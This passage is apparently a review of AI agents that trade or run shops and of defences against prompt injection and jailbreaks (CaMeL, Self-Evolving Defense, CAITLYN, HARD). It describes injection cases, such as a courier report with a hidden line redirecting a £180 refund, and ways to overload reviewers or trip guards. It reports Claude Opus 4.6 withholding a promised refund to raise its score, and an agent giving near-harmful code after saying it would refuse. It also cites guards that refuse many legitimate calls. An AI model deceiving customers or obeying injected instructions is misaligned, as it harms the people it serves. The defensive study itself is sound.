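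HedgeFundAgent, in which many specialised agents advise a manager, also did not succeed reliably across assets. It gained 39.7% on ether and 23.7% on BioMarin, but lost 29.2% on Tesla and 9.1% on bitcoin. The results were identical to two decimal places for all five models. Qian and colleagues suggest that the design smooths out differences between models. But five models are very unlikely to make exactly the same trades for two months, so a fault in the software or the recording seems at least as likely. That possibility weakens their conclusion that an agent's design matters more than the model it uses.

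Some agents were inactive in this test too. DeepFundAgent with GPT-4.1 made 0.44% on bitcoin in two months, and its returns varied so little that it can hardly have traded. Its Sharpe ratio was still 2.45, because the ratio divides return by variability, and the variability was even smaller than the return. Qian and colleagues cite this ratio as evidence that memory helps an agent adapt. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same agent's return and variability were both exactly zero.

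### What two weeks can show

Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1, is a series of public trading contests between language models. In results reported in 2026, only 6 of 32 entries made a profit in contests that lasted about two weeks, and the entries together lost about a third of their capital.

Two weeks is far too short to identify a good trader. Suppose an agent's returns have a standard deviation of 60% a year, which is plausible for risky trades. Over two weeks, luck would typically move its account by about 12% in either direction. An agent skilled enough to earn an extra 10 percentage points a year would gain only about 0.4 extra points in that time. The winner of a two-week contest is therefore quite likely to be a lucky agent that took large risks.

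The results as a group are more informative. If the 32 entries were independent and each had an even chance of making a profit, the chance of six or fewer profiting would be about 0.03%. The entries were not independent, because they traded at the same time and similar models may make similar bets. Trading costs also push the chance of a profit below one half. Even so, losing a third of the capital in two weeks requires large bets, frequent trading or both, so a short contest can reveal reckless trading, though demonstrating skill would take much longer.

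None of the tests described so far included the strongest models of late 2026. TraderBench tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and the twenty-year test used GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may well trade better, but a live test of a new model starts with no past results.

### Do human fund managers do any better?

Most professional fund managers also trail the market over long periods, so it may seem unfair to expect more from an AI agent. William Sharpe's *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) explains why trailing the market is almost unavoidable. Investors who hold the whole market earn the market's return before costs. The other investors together own the rest, which is the same mix of shares, so their average return before costs is the same. They pay more to choose and trade shares, so their average return after costs must be lower.

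This is a good reason not to treat a failure to beat the market as a weakness specific to AI. But the agents often fell short by more than such costs would explain. Many funds charge around 1% a year or less, while on random shares FinAgent trailed buy-and-hold by 2.2 percentage points a year and FinMem by 6.8.

The comparison with fund managers also leaves out what happens when the market changes. An investor might accept a lower average return from a manager who reduced losses in a crash. FinMem and FinAgent had lower Sharpe ratios than buy-and-hold in both the rising years and the falling one, so they offered no such protection. None of these studies gave human managers and agents the same shares, information and limits for several years, as a fair comparison would require. For now, investors have little reason to choose these agents over a cheap index fund, however well human managers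 perform.

### Agents that run a shop

A shopkeeper also faces changing demand, but gets clearer feedback than a trader. For example, if a drink sells out every day, the price is probably too low. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers through Anthropic's chat system.

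The agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lost money. It found suppliers for unusual requests but was slow to respond to demand, and only once raised a price because an item was selling well. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

Customers also talked the agent into giving them discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Nothing in its memory or harness made the new policy last.

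In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Few weeks now ended in a loss. Anthropic had also given the agent better records of its customers and stock, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Since the model changed along with the records and checks, the results do not show how much each contributed. Anthropic considered the required checks especially useful, and a shop could add them without retraining the model.

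The newer agent was still easy to mislead in unfamiliar situations. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until someone told it that US law bans trading in onion futures. Its training had made it eager to help, which is useful in an assistant but risky when running a shop.

Simulations allow many runs under the same conditions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine, with demand that depended on price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs. A person who tried the task once finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, and that result may matter more than the average to an owner with only one shop. Runs often went wrong when the model made a small mistake,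 such as assuming that a delivery had arrived when it had not, and never recovered.

A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, added suppliers who overcharge or fail to deliver, and customers who ask for refunds. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year with an average of about $8,000, a record at the time. It bargained hard with suppliers, but also promised a customer a refund and deliberately did not pay it. The unpaid refund increased its final balance, and so its score. In a real marketplace, the customer could complain to their bank or stop buying, and the resulting losses might appear only months later.

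## How can an agent notice that a situation is unfamiliar, and what should it do then?

A language model may recognise an unfamiliar case or treat it as ordinary, so operators often add separate checks to the harness. A check can compare one case with the training data, look for a change across many cases, or track how often recent predictions were wrong. When new kinds of case are rare, most alarms are false. An alarm also does not show whether an attack or a legitimate change caused it. The agent's response to an alarm therefore matters a lot, as do limits that apply even when there is no alarm.

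### How unusual is this case?

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average of familiar cases, allowing for how much those cases normally vary and which features vary together. Suppose the marketplace records the price and weight of each order as u and v, in standard deviations from the average. If price and weight have a correlation of ρ, the distance d follows from

d² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)

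In this shop, heavy orders usually cost more, and ρ is 0.9. An order two standard deviations above average in both price and weight has a distance of about 2.1. An equally expensive order that is two standard deviations lighter than average has a distance of about 8.9, although neither its price nor its weight would stand out on its own.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies this to the prompts that a language model receives:

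1. A guard model turns each prompt x into a list of numbers, f(x), by averaging the values in its second-to-last layer.
2. From the training prompts, the system calculates the average for safe prompts, the average for unsafe prompts, and a matrix Σ that records how the numbers vary together.
3. It measures the new prompt's distance to each average μ as √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)].
4. It takes the smaller distance and flags the prompt if that distance is above a threshold.

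Another common score is the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any answer. Low confidence counts as a sign of novelty.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures whether a case is new. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would flag dogs as unfamiliar. A random dog picture scored as more unusual than a random familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Similarly, a refund model trained on real photographs may have learned nothing that distinguishes a real tear from a generated one.

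Confidence has a different weakness, which is that a model can be unsure about a familiar kind of claim when the photograph is poor, and very sure about a fake. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more training data do not remove these problems. Their experiments used image classifiers, and they accept that the scores do reasonably well on some standard tests. A score is therefore still useful as a check that takes little compute, but a low distance is weak evidence that a case is safe.

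Operators can also train a small network to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, then flag any input it rebuilds badly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing detectors on agents that learn by trial and error, notes that such a network can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well for them to be flagged.

### Has the stream of cases changed?

Each fake claim may look ordinary while the number of claims rises. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a test that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small departures from normal until luck is an unlikely explanation:

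Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the count on day t, in standard deviations above its usual average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at 0, and the alarm goes off when S passes a threshold h.

Suppose the marketplace normally gets 100 claims a day for broken mugs, with a standard deviation of 10, and sets k to 0.5 and h to 4:

| Day | Claims | zₜ | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
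| 1 | 104 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 97 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 109 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 115 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 108 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 118 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 111 | 1.1 | 4.3 (alarm) |

No single day was even two standard deviations above average, so a rule that triggered only at 130 claims in a day would not have detected the rise.

If the daily counts are independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm about once every 11 months and detect a lasting rise of ten claims a day after about eight days on average. Raising h to 5 reduces false alarms to about one every two and a half years and adds only about two days to the delay. But with h at 4, a fraudster who adds just two or three claims a day would go about 11 weeks on average before triggering the alarm.

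CUSUM is slow to detect small changes in very noisy data. The published trading signals discussed earlier lost about 0.34 percentage points a month, which is small if monthly returns have a standard deviation of 3 points. A CUSUM test tuned to that loss, with one false alarm every 20 years, would take about eight years on average to detect it.

### Are the predictions still reliable?

Conformal inference uses a model's past errors to turn its prediction into a range. If a model's forecasts of a share's volatility were within 5 units of the truth on 90% of past days, the next range is the forecast plus or minus 5. About 90% of such ranges will contain the right answer if old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but a change in the market breaks that condition.

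Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the width as the answers come in. Let α be the share of misses the operator will accept, here 10%. At each step t:

1. The method uses past errors to set a range that should miss with probability αₜ.
2. The true answer arrives, and errₜ is 1 if it lies outside the range and 0 if it lies inside.
3. The method updates its setting: αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

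The tests used a step size γ of 0.005. At that value, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so αₜ stays level if one step in ten is a miss. A run of misses lowers αₜ, so a falling αₜ is a sign that the model no longer fits the market. A trading agent could respond by placing smaller trades.

Whatever the data do, the share of misses over the first T steps satisfies

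|share of misses − α| ≤ [max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (Tγ)

If αₜ falls below 0, the range includes every possible answer, so the next step cannot be a miss and αₜ rises. If αₜ goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next step must be a miss and αₜ falls. αₜ therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since αₜ moves with the running total of misses, that total must also stay close to its target.

With α₁ at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 steps to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of 10%. A marketplace with 10,000 cases a day reaches that number in two days if it learns the answers immediately, but a forecaster making one prediction per trading day needs about 72 years.

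The method can do much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès tried it on 12 stocks, and the proportion of correct ranges stayed close to 90% over two-year windows. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the adaptive version kept working during the 2008 crisis, while a version with fixed α failed. However, they refitted the volatility model to recent prices every day, so they did not test a frozen model. Results were much worse when they did not divide each error by the predicted volatility.

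The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A method could meet it with good ranges on calm days and repeated misses in a crash, or by alternating between ranges that include everything and ranges that include nothing. The 2021 paper also has results for single moments, but they depend on extra assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes those assumptions as unrealistic in practice and drops them. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds up the adaptation and keeps the same long-run guarantee.

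A bigger obstacle for fraud agents is that the method needs the true answer at every step. Volatility is known the next day, but a false claim may come to light months later or never, and an undiscovered fraud does not count as a miss. Gibbs and Candès list delayed answers as an open problem.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is of a new kind, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 100,000 cases it would produce:

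| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 novel cases | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 familiar cases | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are right. In general, if a share π of cases is novel,

share of alarms that are right = π × catch rate / [π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

With 10,000 cases a day, the marketplace would get about 209 alarms, nine or ten of them real. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 17 hours of staff time every day.

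The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be right. Adding a second check of the same quality can help. If the two checks make unrelated errors and the harness acts only when both flag a case, about 69% of alarms are right and the pair still catches about 90% of novel cases. But real checks tend to share errors, because an honest but strange claim often triggers both.

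Alarms also become more reliable as an attack spreads. If 1 case in 50 is new, about half the alarms are right, although the detector is no better than before. An operator could use CUSUM to detect a surge and then take individual alarms more seriously until the surge ends.

### Honest change or attack?

A surge in claims for broken mugs raises the CUSUM total in the same way whether it comes from a gang or from a potter who switched to cheaper packaging. Honest customers also take up habits that used to indicate fraud, such as sending a software agent to do their shopping, and attackers imitate honest customers. Confirmation of which cases were fraud would resolve the uncertainty, but it often arrives too late.

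Meanwhile, the system has to decide how quickly to accept new behaviour as normal. A simple method keeps a moving average:

new average = (1 − r) × old average + r × new case

If r is 0.01, an attacker who sends 69 similar cases in a row moves the average halfway towards them. If r is 0.001, the same shift takes 693 cases. The slower rate makes it harder to pass fraud off as normal, but after a legitimate change, such as the surge in power tool purchases during lockdown, false alarms last about ten times as long.

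OpenEvoShield, the detector for groups of agents described earlier, by default updates its attack classifiers ten times as quickly as its model of normal behaviour. That model is an average surrounded by a boundary, measured by Mahalanobis distance, that contains 95% of past normal activity. In each round, the system compares new messages with recent normal messages and recent attacks, and adjusts both update rates according to how much has changed.

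Zhang and colleagues tested it over 100 rounds, with new variants of known attacks from round 31 and entirely new types from round 71, while normal behaviour also drifted. It caught 61.8% of the new types. A simpler detector that kept training at a single rate caught 19.3%, and INFA-GUARD, a fixed detector, caught 3.1%. False alarms rose from 3.5% of harmless agents in the first 30 rounds to 4.8% in the last 30. Removing parts of the system shows what each one contributes:

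| Version | New attack types caught | Harmless agents flagged, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.8% | 4.8% |
| Same rate for attacks and normal behaviour | 55.3% | 8.5% |
| No updates to normal behaviour | 53.7% | 14.5% |
| No score for unknown attacks | 0% | 3.5% |

The separate rates seem to help mainly by reducing false alarms. Even so, if 1 agent in 1,000 were carrying out a new type of attack, only about 1.3% of the full system's alarms about new attacks would be correct.

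OpenEvoShield trains its classifiers during deployment, so it is a borderline case of adaptation without retraining. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who know how the detector works, and who could try to slowly shift the boundary of what it treats as normal. The paper's closing checklist also describes a different system, PropGuard, which is a reason to wait for an independent test before relying on the reported numbers.

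### What to do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm can depend on how much money is at stake. Suppose a flagged claim has a 4.5% chance of being a fraud that the agent would otherwise pay. A perfect reviewer would save £2.25 on average by checking a £50 claim, and £22.50 by checking a £500 one. If a review costs £4, only the larger claim is worth sending to a person.

For small claims, the agent can ask for more evidence. This costs the shop little, but honest customers lose time and some will give up. The evidence also has to be hard to fake, such as a video call or a returned parcel, because a fraudster with an image generator can supply a second photograph as easily as the first.

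The agent can also go ahead but risk less money, for instance by refunding part of the price now or buying a tenth of the shares it had planned to buy. If the alarm was false, the shop annoys a customer or the trader misses most of a gain. A fraudster may split one £500 claim into ten claims of £50, so the harness needs to add up claims across linked accounts.

Passing the case to a person adds labor costs and delay, and people make mistakes too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions. An attacker can overload them on purpose. Suppose staff can check 200 cases a day and normally receive about that many. If an attacker sent 1,800 strange but harmless claims, staff would have time to check only one case in ten, and the attacker could send the fraudulent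 claim that afternoon.

Referring an agent's tool calls for review can save a lot of legitimate work compared with blocking them. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) presents a system that blocks some calls and flags others for review. An unprotected agent completed 67% of ordinary tasks. With the system, it would complete an estimated 42% if every flagged call ended the task, and 61% if only blocked calls did. The 61% estimate depends on reviewers approving the legitimate calls, and both estimates come from recorded runs, not live ones.

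Stopping is the safest response to a possible theft, but it gives an attacker an easy way to disrupt the business. *CT0* (2026), a paper on AI models for cybersecurity, tested a guard that looks for fixed text patterns. The guard blocked all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without the guard. A seller could exploit such a guard by planting suspicious phrases in reviews of a rival's products, so that shopping agents stop before they buy.

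Not every guard reduces task completion this much. In the same tests, one model-based guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4, but the number of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. These tests used two fixed kinds of attack, so an attacker who adapted might do better against all the guards.

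A trading agent that stops during a crash still loses money if the shares it holds keep falling. Its operator therefore has to decide beforehand whether stopping means only that the agent places no new orders or that it also sells its shares.

### Limits that work without recognising the attack

If an agent is unable to send money to new accounts, even a convincing instruction can't make it do so. A limit like this works against attacks nobody has seen before, but it has to be specific. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must raise a standing rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. The notice contains a hidden instruction to redirect a different payment to the attacker. Both actions use the same tool, so a list of permitted tools can't allow one and block the other. The limit has to specify the payment, the recipient and the amount.

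CaMeL, a system from 2025, goes further by separating untrusted text from the control of actions:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program of tool calls.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, and before each call it checks where the values came from and whether the rules permit that use.

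Sharma and colleagues measured five kinds of limit on 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo. They also counted the attacks each one left open, meaning that it would permit every harmful call the attack needs, so that only the agent's own judgement could stop it. These are the results when Anthropic's Sonnet-5 model writes the rules or judges the calls:

| Limit | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks left open |
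|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, which lists allowed tools and values and updates the list during the task | 87.6% | 87.6% | 34 of 609 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode, which judges each call | 92.4% | 89.0% | 74 of 581 |
| Permission Assistant, which predicts what the user would permit | 85.6% | 74.2% | 25 of 609 |
| CaMeL | 86.6% | 64.9% | 16 of 609 |
| AC4A, which writes its rules once per task | 85.6% | 50.5% | 46 of 609 |

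CaMeL left the fewest attacks open, but it also refused 41.5% of a separate set of calls that were legitimate for the tasks. With the smaller model Haiku-4.5, CaMeL lowered completion only from 77.3% to 73.2%, so the loss in completion depends a lot on the model. AC4A was worse than Progent on both measures, which suggests that badly fitted rules, rather than security itself, cause some of the loss.

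Checking individual calls can also disrupt ordinary tasks less than removing whole tools. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into a check on every call, stopped all the attacks in its test and lowered the completion of ordinary tasks by 8.3 percentage points. Choosing a set of tools at the start of each task and disabling the rest lowered completion by 20.8 points and still let 11.8% of attacks succeed. The test had only 48 ordinary runs per defence, so the estimates of lost completion are rough.

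*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) separates the agent that reads from the agent that acts. Of 649 attacks that had all worked against a single agent, 0.31% still succeeded. However, the attacks had not been adapted to the new design.

Separation does not stop false information from affecting a permitted action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Text hidden in the calendar can change the email's contents, though not its recipient. In the marketplace, CaMeL could prevent a note in a photograph from redirecting the refund to another account, but a convincing picture of torn sheets could still lead to a refund.

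Some jobs also require an agent to act on what it reads, such as the steps in a configuration file. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 41 defences and finds that most cannot support such tasks and 33 need extra computation.

Trading agents also need a cap on how much of the account one share can make up. With a 10% cap, a 30% fall in one share costs at most 3% of the account. The agent that put 80% into one share after reading the news would have lost 24%. The cap reduces gains by the same proportion, and it gives little protection if the agent holds ten technology shares that all fall together.

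A loss cap stops the agent trading, or sells its holdings, once the account has fallen by a set amount. It can't guarantee the sale price. If a share closes at £100 and opens the next morning at £80, an order to sell once the price falls to £95 will execute near £80. A manipulator who knows where the agent must sell can also push the price down briefly and buy the shares cheaply. The agent needs a cumulative cap as well as a daily one, because losing 1% a day for 100 trading days never breaks a 2% daily limit but loses about 63% of the money. A shop can also cap its total daily refunds, though fraudsters who use up the allowance by noon will leave honest customers waiting until the next day.

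## How can an agent learn from new attacks while its weights stay fixed?

An agent can learn from an attack if the software around the model records what went wrong and retrieves the record when a similar case arrives. The record can be an example placed in the model's context, a rule written from past incidents, or a new check in the software itself. In tests, learned rules have cut the success rate of some attacks from about 50% to under 10%, and in one case to under 1%. The attacks in these tests mostly resembled the ones the agents had learned from, so the results are weaker evidence about entirely new kinds of attack.

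### Examples in the context

The simplest method is to put a few past attacks in the model's context, with the right answer beside each. The marketplace's operators could do this in minutes with confirmed fakes, but each example makes every later case slightly slower and more expensive to process.

Examples do not always help. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, compared two versions of a judge, here a language model that reads a text and labels it as an attack or harmless. One version had only written instructions, and the other also had four worked examples. These are the shares of attacks that each version caught:

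| Test set | Instructions only | With four examples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 100% | 100% |
| ASPI | 76.3% | 69.9% |
| SafeClawBench | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| AgentDefense | 63.2% | 58.0% |

The examples may have made the judge less suspicious of attacks that looked different from them. When the judges protected five working agents on SafeClawBench, the examples slightly reduced successful attacks for three agents and slightly increased them for two, but all five differences were small enough to be due to chance. For the web agents described earlier, worked examples stopped all the older attacks, but 37% of new ones still got through.

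### Retrieving similar incidents

A marketplace with hundreds of confirmed frauds can't fit them all into the context, and most would be irrelevant to any particular claim. Instead, the harness can keep them in memory and look up the most similar ones. It uses an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If φ(x) is the list for the new case and φ(p) is the list for a stored item, their similarity is

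s(x, p) = φ(x) · φ(p) / (|φ(x)| × |φ(p)|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, measured how much retrieval helps and what more elaborate steps add. They used an agent built on the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the tests, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, are automated attackers that rewrite a jailbreak after reading the agent's replies. The other, RedCode, checks whether a coding agent carries out risky actions. The table shows attack success rates:

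| What the agent can draw on | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Past incidents | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Rules written from the incidents | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| The same kind of rules, organised in a tree | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

Retrieving past incidents accounts for at least two-thirds of the total reduction on each test, so a shop could get much of the benefit from a fairly simple system. Rules probably help further because one rule can cover many attacks with different wording, while a stored incident includes names and details specific to that case.

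### One episode of Self-Evolving Defense

The full system, Self-Evolving Defense (SED), keeps both the incidents and the rules. Le and colleagues state its objective as

minimise (1/T) Σ yₜ, subject to (1/|B|) Σ U(τₜ, xₜ) ≥ (1 − δ) × U₀

Here T is the number of cases, and yₜ is 1 if an attack succeeds in case t and 0 if not. τₜ is the record of what the agent did with request xₜ, and U is 1 if the agent completed the task. The second sum covers B, the cases where the operator can check completion. U₀ is the share of tasks that an undefended agent completes when not under attack, and δ is the relative loss the operator will accept.

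If the undefended agent completes 90% of its tasks and δ is 5%, the defended agent must complete at least 85.5%. This constraint rules out an agent that refuses every request. SED does not test each new rule against the constraint during learning, but Le and colleagues measured the effect on legitimate tasks afterwards.

Suppose the marketplace uses SED, and a buyer supports a £180 claim with a courier's damage report. The report includes a line addressed to the claims system, which states that the courier has already approved the refund and gives a new bank account for it. The episode would go like this:

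1. *Retrieve rules.* The harness scores its stored rules against the buyer's request. It adds up to three to the context, with no more than two from the same family, along with the general rule above each. The minimum score is 0.70. A rule about repeated claims scores 0.74 and one about missing parcels scores 0.71, but neither mentions documents.
2. *Act.* The agent reads the report, follows the hidden line and sends £180 to the new account.
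3. *Judge.* A separate call to the same language model examines the whole record, including the tools' replies. It labels the episode harmful, describes the failure and picks out the line that caused it.
4. *Store the failure.* The harness saves the record with this diagnosis. It does not save harmless episodes or refusals.
5. *Write a rule.* A language model turns the incident into at most three rules. Each has a name, a description, a scope, signs to look for, a response and a note on the harm. One of them applies to claims with attachments. It tells the agent to look for documents that give payment instructions, ignore those instructions and continue assessing the claim.
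6. *Place it in the tree.* The harness compares the new rule's name with the existing names. If none scored at least 0.55, the rule would start a new family. A rule about approval notes in product descriptions scores 0.68, so a language model decides how the two are related. It groups them under a more general rule that text from buyers or sellers can't authorise payments or changes to accounts.

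A week later, another buyer uploads a repair invoice with a similar hidden line. Neither of the specific rules mentions invoices, but the general one covers them. The harness still has to retrieve the general rule, and at the start of the episode it can search using only the buyer's ordinary request. In tests on business software, SED therefore repeated the search at every turn.

The model may still ignore a retrieved rule, as it may any instruction in its context. In one of SED's remaining failures, the agent said it would not provide code for stealing passwords from a database, then gave an example that did nearly that.

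### How well Self-Evolving Defense worked

The table compares SED on DeepSeek V4 Flash with the best of four other defences in each test. DRIFT checks tool calls against limits based on the user's task, and SafeHarbor retrieves safety rules from a memory that does not learn from the agent's failures.

| Test | Undefended | Best other defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, prompt injection | 49.0% | 3.7% (DRIFT) | 0.42% |
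| AutoDAN-Turbo, adaptive jailbreaks | 98.0% | 79.7% (DRIFT) | 17.8% |
| X-Teaming, adaptive jailbreaks | 50.0% | 35.2% (SafeHarbor) | 7.8% |
| AgentHarm, harmful requests with several steps (average harm score) | 42.6% | 1.6% (SafeHarbor) | 6.2% |
| CWE-538, code that exposes sensitive information | 19.2% | 1.5% (DRIFT) | 2.9% |

SafeHarbor prevented more harm than SED on AgentHarm, but it also reduced the average score on legitimate tasks more. That score fell from 67.3% to 41.8% with SafeHarbor and to 63.1% with SED. On CWE-538, DRIFT's lead over SED is small, and the grading may be too unreliable to show which is better, since two patches that added similar logging statements to the same program received different verdicts.

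On AgentDojo, SED raised the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack from 44.4% to 87.9% without reducing the share completed when there was no attack. An attack success rate of 0.42% means that about four of the benchmark's 949 attacks succeeded. But the injected notes that Le and colleagues reproduce from AgentDojo and a similar test, AgentDyn, begin with the same words. A rule learned from one such note would fit many others, so the near-zero rate may be largely due to this repetition.

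Le and colleagues scored SED on each attack before it could learn from that attack, which makes this a fair test of learning during deployment. They also cleared its memory before each benchmark, so the results do not show whether rules learned from jailbreaks also help against prompt injection.

The evidence is better that early lessons keep working within one kind of attack. Le and colleagues let SED learn from X-Teaming's attempts at the first 100 harmful requests, then froze its rules. X-Teaming succeeded on 13.4% of requests over the whole run, compared with 23.4% against an undefended agent and 9.4% when SED kept learning. This test used GLM-5.2, a stronger open model.

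Stronger models leave less for SED to improve. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 19.4% of the time against Kimi K3 without a defence, so switching from DeepSeek to Kimi K3 helped about as much as adding SED to DeepSeek. Adding SED to Kimi K3 lowered the attack's success rate to 10.4%. On several fixed tests, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 already resisted attacks so well that Le and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

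Kimi K3 was still vulnerable to prompt injection. In software for managing customer records, hidden instructions succeeded 41.3% of the time without a defence and 3.3% with SED. None of these tests included the strongest closed models, which may have less to gain.

### Turning missed attacks into filters

CAITLYN, a system by Liang and colleagues, turns missed attacks into small programs that scan text before it reaches the agent. These programs can block an attack even if the agent would have obeyed it. A language model then checks whatever the programs let through.

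When an attack gets past both, another language model proposes a new pattern to detect it. This model receives a summary of the attack, including its length and keywords, and a few similar past attacks. An automatic test accepts the pattern only if it matches every sample of the new attack and flags no more than one of five harmless texts. A final filter removes patterns that are too broad.

Liang and colleagues tested CAITLYN on Emerging, a collection of 200 new prompt injections from nine families. Many look like ordinary business information, such as a supplier's contact record that contains the attacker's address. CAITLYN let through 77.0% to 79.5% of the attacks on three agents without an update, and 38.5% to 39.5% after one.

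That improvement probably includes attacks that CAITLYN had learned from. Liang and colleagues set aside 100 of the 200 attacks for testing, but they report that the updated version blocked 113 attacks in a later experiment, more than the held-out set contains. In a separate experiment that counted only held-out attacks, CAITLYN's detection rate rose from 16% to 30%. The experiments used different learned rules and measured slightly different things, but the smaller gain is the better guide to how CAITLYN handles attacks it has not seen.

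Even the held-out attacks came from families that CAITLYN had just analyzed. Two of its rules caught every held-out attack in their families, which suggests the gains were concentrated in a few families. When CAITLYN analyzed all the missed attacks at once, it found no pattern that matched them all and learned nothing.

Liang and colleagues then showed the learned rules to an automated attacker and gave it five tries to rewrite each of the 113 blocked attacks. Fifty of them contained a web address or similar text that the rules matched and the attacker was not allowed to change. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 past the rules. A criminal could register a new address, so the rules may not stop those 50 attacks in practice either.

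Another update caught all 38 rewritten attacks, but raised the false alarm rate on harmless text from 0.4% to 2.0%. A marketplace with 10,000 harmless cases a day would go from 40 false alarms a day to 200. Liang and colleagues did not let the attacker respond to the update, so it is unclear how many rounds of attacks and updates the defence could handle before it blocked too much honest business.

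### Changing the harness

HARD, the system from Ruan and colleagues that repairs the harness after failed runs, can edit two parts of it. One is a written security policy in the agent's context, and the other is a gate that can block tool calls. After a batch of failures, HARD works as follows:

1. A language model called the router reads the record of each failure. It chooses the gate if the harm came from a tool call with a recognisable pattern, and the policy if avoiding the harm requires judgement about intent or authority.
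2. If the router's confidence in choosing the gate is below 0.55, HARD changes the policy instead, because a badly written gate can block honest work.
3. Another model edits the chosen part. Its instructions are to write general principles and avoid details that appear only in the test.

In response to the false courier's report, HARD might add a rule to the policy that uploaded documents can't authorise payments. It might also create a gate that blocks refunds to any account other than the one the buyer paid from. Like the limits described earlier, the gate would have stopped the £180 payment even if the model had failed to follow the policy.

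Ruan and colleagues divided each of four kinds of attack into halves. HARD learned from one half, and they tested it on the other, which contained 52 to 83 attacks. This keeps the test attacks separate from those used for learning, although both halves came from the same collection. They also tried two kinds of adaptive attack. The table shows attack success rates:

| Attack | Undefended | Policy only | Gate only | Both |
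|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions from the user | 66.3% | 16.9% | 53.0% | 12.1% |
| Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 20.5% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9% | 32.7% | 30.8% | 13.9% |
| Poisoned skills (reusable instructions or code) | 60.5% | 12.3% | 45.7% | 7.4% |
| Attacker rewrites the request after failures | 36.1% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 26.5% |
| Attacker spreads the attack over several requests | 30.9% | 4.8% | 26.5% | 12.1% |

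For the first four attacks with both parts switched on, the results in the paper's text (15.4%, 1.0%, 6.7% and 10.2%) differ from those in its table. The paper also describes the results as averages of four runs in one place and as a single run in another. The broad pattern holds either way, but small differences in the table are weak evidence.

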